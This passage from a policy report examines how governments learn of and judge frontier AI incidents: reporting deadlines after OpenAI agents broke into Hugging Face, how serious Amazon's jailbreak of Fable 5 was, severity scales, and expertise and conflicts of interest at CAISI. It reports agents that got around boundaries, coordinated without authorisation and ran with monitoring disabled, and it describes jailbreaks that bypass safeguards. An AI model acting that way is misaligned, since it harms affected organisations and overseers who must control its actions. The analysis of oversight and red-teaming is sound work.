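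The EU rules cover cyberattacks more explicitly, but it is uncertain how they apply to a model that never reaches the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sold to the public, had a smaller role.

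Even a law that plainly covered the break-in might have made little difference, because every reporting deadline runs from when the company recognises an incident. Counted from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before any of these deadlines. Counted from 5 July, when responders found the compromised server, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July and the five-day deadline on 10 July, just before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But nobody outside OpenAI was then known to have been harmed, so the company would have had a good argument that it had nothing to report.

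State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has an interest in saying so, particularly as a candidate for Congress, but SB 1047 did include yearly outside audits, which might have caught a weak escalation process before any deadline began. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

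A report to California also does not go directly to anyone who can restrict a model. SB 53 lets Cal OES share reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but does not let it take a model offline. The state attorney general can seek penalties in court. The legal power behind the June shutdown belongs to the federal Commerce Department, which has no part in California's reporting system.

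Federal action could still displace the state duties. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, and in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Mission Local noted.

### Gold Eagle and whistleblowers

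Another channel is the Treasury's voluntary clearinghouse under the June 2 executive order, known as Gold Eagle, but it carries news about software flaws, which can leave out much of an incident, as the July break-in shows. OpenAI told JFrog about the first server flaw within about a day of its responders finding the compromise, but took another two weeks to establish that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A clearinghouse could have quickly alerted everyone who used JFrog's product to the flaw, but officials reading that alert would have had no reason to ask what OpenAI's agents were doing.

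An employee can also go to the authorities directly. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. In the EU, the AI Office has a confidential reporting tool, and the bloc's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

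These protections are most useful when employees know that something is seriously wrong and managers are hiding it. They would have been little help at OpenAI in June, because the on-call staff apparently thought that the agents' behaviour did not justify stopping a test, so they had nothing alarming to disclose. A worried engineer outside the safety teams might not have counted as a protected employee under SB 53, and would have had trouble showing that a misused software server threatened a catastrophe.

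Journalists have sometimes found out first. Mission Local reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May, in which autonomous agents had taken over a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

### Fast reports and staged reports

Shorter deadlines and lower thresholds would bring officials more news, but much of it might be useless. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a closer review by Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A government office that received every flag would learn almost nothing. Somebody at the company has to filter them, and OpenAI made its mistake at that step in June.

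Fast reporting can also make companies more cautious about what they put in writing. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later company research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that anything candid the lab writes may be cited in a complaint. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified.

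Staged reporting is meant to ease both problems. The company first sends a short notice of the basic facts, then adds causes and details as it learns them. The EU code already works this way. After the initial report, a company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Anthropic's experience supports this approach. Most of the facts in its July announcement proved correct, including the number of organisations affected in those three incidents and the steps it had taken. But it had to correct its explanation of the models' behaviour and add the incident its search had missed. A first notice limited to what had happened, who was affected and whether the danger was over would have needed little correction, and officials would have known that the explanation was still to come.

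Staged reports are a weaker answer to legal caution, because even a two-line notice records when a company knew about a problem, which is often what a plaintiff most wants to prove. Legislators could bar courts from treating an early notice as an admission of fault, but this would make suits like California's harder to win. Short notices also may not reduce the number of unimportant reports. They are easy to send, so a nervous company may send more of them, and the receiving desk needs staff who can tell which ones deserve a phone call.

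How well reporting works depends largely on what triggers the first notice. A trigger based on harm would have missed OpenAI's warnings of 27 June and 5 July, while one based on every odd log entry would produce more notices than the desk could handle. METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

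OpenAI is drawing up triggers for its own staff, which include attempts by agents to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination among agents. Both had happened by 27 June. The company's plan also specifies who will decide when to stop a test and when to notify affected parties, but that list of decisions does not mention governments. A regulator could require a short notification whenever one of the more serious internal triggers is met, so that on-call staff would not have to judge separately whether the event legally counts as an incident.

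## How can officials judge within hours whether a reported jailbreak is serious?

A jailbreak report usually proves only that a model gave an answer its developer meant to block. How serious that is depends on what the answer lets someone do that they could not already do with other tools. A jailbroken model that explains a software flaw already listed in public databases has hardly helped an attacker. The jailbreak is more serious if the model finds an unknown flaw in software that banks rely on and no other available model can find it.

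In June, the administration and Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models in different ways. An administration official, comparing whole models, told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. By that standard, Fable 5 becomes a threat as soon as anyone gets past its safeguards, because the underlying model is Mythos 5. Anthropic compared only the results in Amazon's report with what weaker models could produce. The official's approach makes sense if one successful bypass suggests that worse ones will follow, while Anthropic's makes sense if a narrow bypass reveals little about whether anyone can reach the model's most dangerous abilities.

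### The comparison tests

Anthropic published its results on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

| Result in Amazon's report | Weaker models that Anthropic named as able to match it |
|---|---|
| Finding the vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrating how to exploit one of them | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

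It is plausible that every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, given the material Amazon used. Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers worked with open-source code that had publicly known flaws and with new code in which they had planted flaws. She writes that they tried Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5. If the report included Opus's results, officials already had part of the comparison on 12 June.

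Tests on known and planted flaws do not show whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find unknown flaws that other widely available models miss. Anthropic classes that kind of help as high-risk and aims to block it. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe trying the technique on harder code.

Anthropic also gave no success rates. A model that finds a flaw in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in 20 attempts, so both this model and one that succeeds every time "could" find the flaw. The second model would be much more useful to an attacker.

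The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in the report. The rate might be higher or lower against a slightly changed version.

All these figures come from the company that wanted its product back on sale, though other testers with Amazon's report could check them.

### What the government, Amazon and outside experts said

CAISI's praise for the old and new safeguards is public only through Anthropic, which Cybersecurity Dive cites as its source. The praise is about how hard the safeguards are to bypass and doesn't cover what someone gains by bypassing them.

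According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to audit Amazon's finding and acted against the models after the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails. If that sequence is right, the order rested partly on the government's own check. The NSA's reported conclusion, like CAISI's, concerns the safeguards, and the two are compatible because strong safeguards can still fail. Neither agency has publicly compared Amazon's results with those of weaker models.

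CAISI researchers joined the talks at the Commerce Department that ended on Monday 15 June. Afterwards, three people briefed on the talks said the administration still believed that users could disable some guardrails and reach Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). When the export controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He did not say how serious the jailbreak had been in the statement, which was quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

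Amazon has not publicly rated its own finding either, though AWS welcomed Fable 5 back to its cloud service in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

The most public challenge to the order came from security professionals. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. The signatories argued that Amazon's research concerned whether a piece of code was insecure, which any model must be able to judge to write secure code. They said GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could make the same judgement. They also wanted any future regulation to rest on scientific evaluations and a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety required.

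The letter had more than 40 signatures on Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatures are weaker evidence about Amazon's report than their number suggests, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read it. But they did have first-hand knowledge of the rival models in the comparison, since many of them use those models for security audits every day.

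Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders use these to understand what they need to fix, and attackers can use them as a blueprint. But according to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks, and Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs.

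The letter also had critics within the profession. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, thought its statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down offensive abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. The signatories had called Mythos-class models good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, while Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. The signatories' case did not depend on how Mythos compares with other models, because Amazon's finding could be minor even if Mythos is the most capable.

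### Two severity scales

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to sort the good from the bad.
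- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to produce a working attack, once they know the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

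Assessors add the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the finding CJS-0 and stop there. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which they may raise if, for example, a single output is dangerous in itself, nobody can fix the weakness soon, or the weakness can be combined with other known ones.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today does not, because every scanner already detects it.

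Ben Hayum of CNAS had proposed a different scale on 26 June, for government use. It also has four axes, but no numbers or formula:

- Universality runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields.
- Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available material to severe harms otherwise out of reach.
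- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Hayum's scale covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, and its depth axis separates a model that answers one question from one that can carry out an attack. Anthropic's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and has no separate depth axis, although a technique that covers several steps of an attack would score higher for breadth. Hayum's diffusion axis combines how easy a technique is to obtain with how easy it is to use. Anthropic's draft rates these separately, which distinguishes a published technique that takes an expert 50 attempts from a secret one that works first time.

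Anthropic's cut-off at zero is practical for busy officials because it removes trivial reports before anyone spends time on the other axes. It also makes the result depend heavily on what assessors compare the jailbreak with. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a test of four models in which the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. If assessors count what a cheaply jailbroken rival can do as already available, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. If they don't, the scale may overstate what an attacker gains.

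Neither scale measures how much defenders would lose from the response or lets assessors record how sure they are. Both matter to an official choosing between a patch and a withdrawal.

The industry framework that Anthropic promised in June is now a formal proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. No government appears to have adopted it so far.

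### Scoring Amazon's report

The table applies both scales to what is public about Amazon's finding.

| Axis | Public evidence | Provisional score | Is it settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (Anthropic) | Weaker models matched the reported results, but officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities | 0 | No: the published tests are Anthropic's own and cover only the reported results |
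| Breadth (Anthropic) | Several vulnerabilities and one demonstration | Above 0 | Partly: the number of types of flaw is not public |
| Ease of weaponization (Anthropic) | Simple requests, followed by several manual steps | Middling | No: there are no published success rates |
| Discoverability (Anthropic) | Confidential on 12 June, public by 15 June | Uncertain on 12 June, full score by 15 June | Only for the later date |
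| Universality (CNAS) | Several pieces of code, all in cybersecurity | Many prompts in one field | Partly: nobody has published how widely it worked |
| Depth (CNAS) | Researchers did some of the steps by hand | Below a long agentic task | No: the length of the conversations is not public |
| Unlocks (CNAS) | The same as for capability gain | Low | No, for the same reasons |
| Diffusion (CNAS) | One confirmed team on 12 June, public by 15 June | Low on 12 June, highest by 15 June | Only for the later date |

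The finding scores CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale only because of the first row, capability gain. If government testers had found even a small gain, the other three axes would have counted too, and the total could have risen by several points. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about that one score, which officials could have asked a laboratory to check.

The 12 June scores for how far the technique had spread are uncertain because nobody has established who else had it. Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June that Moussouris found the technique easy, so others could have found it independently. CNAS wrote that officials had heard of jailbreaks by several companies besides Amazon, whereas Anthropic believed there was only one. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already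 used Amazon's jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, the technique's spread was already a serious concern before the order.

One of Moussouris's arguments could raise the score. She thinks developers cannot meaningfully fix the behaviour without making models worse at defence, and Anthropic treats the lack of an early fix as one reason to move a finding up a level. She would answer that helping people repair code is not a weakness. Anthropic's list of blocked uses does not quite settle this, because it classes repairing known flaws as benign and developing exploits as high-risk, yet a script that tests whether a repair works can look much like an exploit.

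### A standing process and matched responses

Hayum wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. For each report, they would reproduce the attack and variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity, share the findings within the government and decide what they could safely tell the public.

The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead, because the balance can shift quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

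A government process would also give outside researchers somewhere besides the lab to report jailbreaks. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that labs listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee action. Anthropic has since created a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, but the company still decides how serious each report is.

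The agencies would need enough skilled people to do the testing. In June, Axios expected the new federal clearinghouse to sort jailbreak reports, but noted doubts about how much cybersecurity talent the administration still had after several White House departures.

Under Hayum's plan, a more severe jailbreak would bring a stronger and faster response. The options range from patching the one technique to cutting off public access, with broader fixes to the safeguards and limiting access to users with verified identities in between. The government can also help protect the systems attackers are likely to target.

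Each option has limits. A patch can block legitimate work, as Anthropic's new classifier does. Identity checks have to exist before the emergency, and Anthropic wrote in July that it would keep blocking high-risk security work until it had better ways to give access only to trustworthy users. Cutting off access is quick, but defenders lose the model along with attackers. Strengthening other systems may take weeks, so it cannot replace a same-day decision about the model.

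### What six hours allows

Suppose a report reaches the testers at noon and officials want advice by six. The testers first need the exact prompts and outputs, and should ask the sender who else has them. They can rerun the prompts on the model many times, count the successes, and look up whether the flaws are already public. At the same time, they can give several other models the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and no extra hints. Two specialists can then grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Meanwhile, the lab can search its recent traffic for other users of the technique.

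Officials can probably judge a finding as small as Amazon's within hours if the testers already have accounts, computing power and permission to see the report. Anthropic's review took about two weeks, but that included training and testing a new classifier.

Six hours is too short to find out everything the technique might unlock. Testers could try a few harder targets, and one clear success would be enough to raise the alarm, but a few failures would prove little. With Fable 5, UK AISI needed about two more days to get from single answers to several steps of a malicious task. Six hours is also too short to measure how much the jailbreak helps real attackers or to build a careful repair. Intelligence agencies would have to find out whether a foreign group has already used it, and they may not know by evening.

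On 12 June, such a test might have shown officials that the reported results were minor and the technique was simple enough to spread, but left its effect on harder code unknown. They could reasonably have asked for a short pause while testers tried the harder code. To justify keeping the model offline for longer, they would have needed more evidence, such as proof that the technique worked on that code or proof of the suspected Chinese access.

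## Can secondments and hires from labs supply the missing expertise?

A six-hour test of a jailbreak needs people who have done that kind of work before. An office with the prompts, the unprotected model and enough computing power can still misjudge the results if nobody there has spent time watching frontier models fail. Most people with that experience work for the labs or recently left them.

### What people know that documents leave out

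Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that its owner cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins showed how much it can matter in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. Papers describing the design were available, but Collins found that every team that built a working copy had been in contact with people who already had one running.

Interpreting an AI test result takes similar experience. Suppose a model fails 19 of 20 hacking tasks. It may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, lost its connection to a tool, or refused to try. These causes have very different implications for safety, but a summary may count them all as failures. Someone who has run such tests will ask for the transcripts before believing the score.

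Former lab staff also know whom to call. A chief executive can explain a company's position to a minister, but the engineer who knows whether a classifier can be retrained overnight may have no public role. On 12 June the cabinet members spoke to Amodei, but Anthropic's senior technical staff did not reach Washington until that weekend.

Experience at a lab also helps officials judge whether the lab's silence is a bad sign, which others have to guess. A former employee who knows that the relevant test takes two days won't worry about hearing no result on the first evening, but will start to worry on the fourth day.

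A former employee's technical knowledge of a lab goes out of date quickly because labs keep replacing their models and monitoring systems. Someone who left two years ago may still know the right people but not how the current safeguards work. Their knowledge is most current just after they leave, when friendships, shares and loyalties also tie them most closely to the lab.

### Ways of bringing lab experience into government

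A secondment, the temporary posting of an employee to another organisation, is one of several ways to move expertise between labs and governments. The terms of these arrangements vary considerably.

| Arrangement | Who pays | To whom the person answers | What they may see | Where they usually go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee on secondment to government | The lab, the government or both | A government manager, though the lab may remain the employer | What the agreement and their security clearance allow | Back to the lab |
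| Permanent hire from a lab | The government | The government | Whatever the job requires, except in cases they must stay out of | Another public post, or industry |
| Lab engineers sent in during a crisis | The lab | The lab | Their own company's systems, and whatever officials share | Back to the lab within weeks |
| Official placed inside a lab | The government | The government | What a law or agreement opens to them | Another public post, or industry |
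| Part-time adviser or reservist | Each employer, for its own hours | The government on duty, the company otherwise | What their duties and clearance allow | They never left the company |

Secondments from labs are a particular problem for a testing body because it holds confidential information about several competitors. An engineer on loan from one lab could learn how a rival's unreleased model works and then go back to building a competing one. A confidentiality agreement helps, but the engineer will still remember what they learned, and the rival might share less with the testers. Having secondees train government staff or build testing tools is safer than letting them examine another company's model.

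The US Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms, with OpenAI among its partner companies. Companies can also lend experienced managers, who take leave from their jobs. The programme exists mainly to modernise federal technology, so it is not a ready supply of people to test frontier models.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) recommends authorising the Tech Force and adding a "Tech Force Reserve", whose members would not have to interrupt their private careers. The US Army already has a similar unit, Detachment 201. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives into the unit as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research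 chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year.

That is only three working weeks, which is enough to advise generals on what to buy or whom to recruit. It is much less useful in an emergency, when the reservist's company may need them at the same time. The unit also shows how quickly such appointments can create the appearance of a conflict of interest. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The Army had to expect people to ask whether Weil's commission influenced the award, although the timing doesn't show that it did.

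Engineers sent in during a crisis, as Anthropic's were in June, have the most current knowledge. They can explain how a safeguard works and change it the same week. But their employer has a stake in the outcome, so officials need their own specialists to check what they say. Officials from many agencies joined the Commerce Department's technical discussions in June, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA, according to Axios. One of its sources thought this was far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally attract.

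Placing officials inside a lab would let them build their own knowledge before a crisis, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. METR's six days at OpenAI came close to this, but its staff were there at the company's invitation.

### Pay, and how UK AISI recruits

UK AISI has relied heavily on permanent hires. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. The institute advertises technical jobs openly and adds a technical allowance to the civil service salary. According to its 2025 advertisements, most offers were between £65,000 and £145,000. Recruits also get to test frontier models before their release, which few employers outside the labs can offer.

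The top of that range is about $190,000, close to the limit on ordinary US federal salaries, which is just under $200,000. So Britain has not solved the problem by outbidding Washington, and neither government pays nearly as much as the labs. The Wall Street Journal calculated at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards may inflate that average, but a specialist who moved to CAISI could still expect to give up most of their income.

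The two institutes differ more clearly in their budgets. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget higher, at $15 million, but estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. That would roughly match the British institute's budget.

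Federal hiring rules are an obstacle as well as money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* points out that these rules make it hard to recruit and keep top technical staff quickly. The America First Policy Institute, which is closer to the administration, makes the same complaint and adds that low-prestige jobs and diversity requirements put candidates off. Both organisations support the administration's wish for more AI expertise, so pay scales, procedures and a lack of money probably explain the slow progress more than political opposition does.

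Congress could help with some of this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law. The bill is meant to authorise funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The Institute for Progress also proposes a foundation attached to NIST that could pay for a talent pipeline. If labs donated to the foundation, it would need strict rules to prevent them from funding the careers of the people who test them.

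Governments can also look for expertise outside the labs. New York is setting up a centre for AI safety research that will draw on more than 80 researchers, who will stay at their universities and use the state's shared computing resources, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026). The state therefore doesn't have to outbid the labs for staff. University researchers could run comparison tests and check a company's statistics, though they are less likely than lab staff to have inside knowledge of how a lab's monitoring works.

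### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

The published accounts disagree about the reason. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Her sources said the department chose a replacement while Burns was still onboarding.

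The department's explanation doesn't contradict the Post's account, since "a different direction" could mean almost anything. The timing makes that account plausible, because the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Yet the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model, at the time. If these reports are right, one part of the government was relying on Anthropic's model while another treated a former Anthropic researcher as unsuitable to run the office that tests such models.

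Burns might have prevented the confusion of 12 June, less than two months later, if he had been allowed to take part. He would have understood how Anthropic tests its models, and could have explained to cabinet members what a narrow jailbreak was. But federal ethics rules might have kept him out of the dispute over Fable 5. They normally bar officials from cases involving a company that employed them within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

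His absence probably mattered more in the weeks before the crisis and in CAISI's other work. A director with his background could have recruited former colleagues, recognised weak test designs, and interpreted results from Google or xAI expertly and with less of a conflict of interest. He could also have set up a routine comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models for other people to carry out. Nobody can know whether he would have done so, and officials with a low opinion of Anthropic might have ignored anything he built.

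### A centre without a permanent head

Chris Fall, who took the job instead, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had no reported ties to a frontier lab. He held technical meetings in Washington during the June dispute, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. He resigned in July after three months in the job.

A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary (Axios' *Scoop*). But in April the department announced him simply as the next director, and said he brought the scientific leadership America needed to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. Either it left out an important fact in April or it found a convenient explanation in July. In either case, labs and other agencies had to get used to a third CAISI leader within months.

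That leader is Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who became director of NIST on 30 June. He also became acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November ABC News found that the head of NIST was still filling in.

The instability predates Burns. Fortune (2025) reported that when the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, NIST also had no permanent director and staff were waiting to learn whether they would lose their jobs. Kelly wrote then that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. She had reason to praise her own team, but if she was roughly right, the government had few other sources of that skill when experienced people left.

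The White House was losing specialists as well. In June, Sriram Krishnan, one of the main designers of its AI policy, was preparing to leave, as was Thomas Lind, head of policy for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. An expert adviser there needed to know which of the two would listen, a kind of tacit knowledge that a newcomer from a lab would lack.

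### Reporting to the White House

By the autumn CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it was less clear who ran it. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, including a senior Commerce official's statement that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was already helping to run the centre when the Fable 5 dispute began.

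In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

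There is a reasonable case for the closer link. In June, government testers' findings may never have reached the cabinet members deciding what to do about Fable 5. A tester who works down the corridor from Cairncross can show him a result within minutes and tell him which questions it leaves open. Supporters also told ABC News that the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

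Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. An administration in dispute with a company might instead press its testers to find a problem. An informal reporting line makes either pressure harder to detect, because it leaves no clear record of who asked for what. Outsiders also cannot compare the centre's conclusions with what officials say in public, because the centre no longer publishes its reports on models.

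No one has produced evidence that the White House has changed a test result. As a modest safeguard, testers could write down and date their findings before discussing them with political staff, and give the same document to Commerce, the White House and the relevant committees of Congress. The findings could stay classified. Officials could still overrule the testers, but they would find it harder to claim later that the testers had agreed with them.

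### Conflicts of interest

If the government excluded everyone with lab ties, it would have very few people who have worked on frontier models, but admitting them freely would let companies, or former employees with a grudge, influence how those companies are overseen. The US institute handled this problem differently under the previous administration. In 2024 it made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety, according to BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors.

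Christiano gave up the trusteeship to take the job. His links to the two labs were at least as strong as Burns's, but the government managed them instead of disqualifying him. No public evidence has emerged that his background distorted the institute's work, though this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders could see little of the testing.

People also move from government to the labs. Kelly later joined Anthropic, one of the companies her institute had tested. This may have been proper, and a lab gains from employing someone who understands what government testers need. But her successors and their staff can see that good jobs are available at the companies they examine. They may go easier on those companies even if no one offers them anything.

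Conflicts of interest can be less direct. Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to bring in staff who went on to support policies that Anthropic also favoured, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He and those staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. After leaving the White House, Matheny also served for a time as a trustee of Anthropic's trust.

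This does not show that the investor's money changed anyone's advice. People who worry about AI risk tend to share funders, employers and opinions, and it is hard to say which came first. But a disclosure form that covers only a person's own employers and shares could miss such a link, and critics who find it later will assume the money influenced the advice.

### How well the usual remedies work

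Recusal, or staying out of particular cases, is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. It suits bank supervision because the United States has thousands of banks, and an examiner who once worked for one can spend a career on the others. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a former Anthropic engineer at CAISI would have to sit out a large share of the important cases, including all those where inside knowledge of Anthropic would help most.

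A narrower recusal might let the agency use some of that knowledge. The engineer could answer factual questions in writing, such as how long a classifier takes to retrain, while colleagues without ties to the company judged severity and advised ministers. The agency would need to agree on these limits in advance, since its lawyers are unlikely to work them out carefully under a 90-minute deadline.

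Selling their lab shares removes recruits' most obvious conflict of interest. A recruit who kept $5 million of a lab's stock would gain or lose $200,000, more than a year's federal pay, whenever the company's value moved by 4%. US law lets officials who must sell to comply with ethics rules postpone the capital gains tax. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and selling them doesn't remove the conflicts created by friendships at the lab or the hope of returning there.

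Cooling-off periods address that hope. Congress introduced one for senior bank examiners after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. Senate investigators found that the lead examiner had advised in 2001 against formal action over the bank's weak money-laundering controls, then took a senior job there the following year. By law, senior examiners must now wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they supervised, but they can join a different bank immediately.

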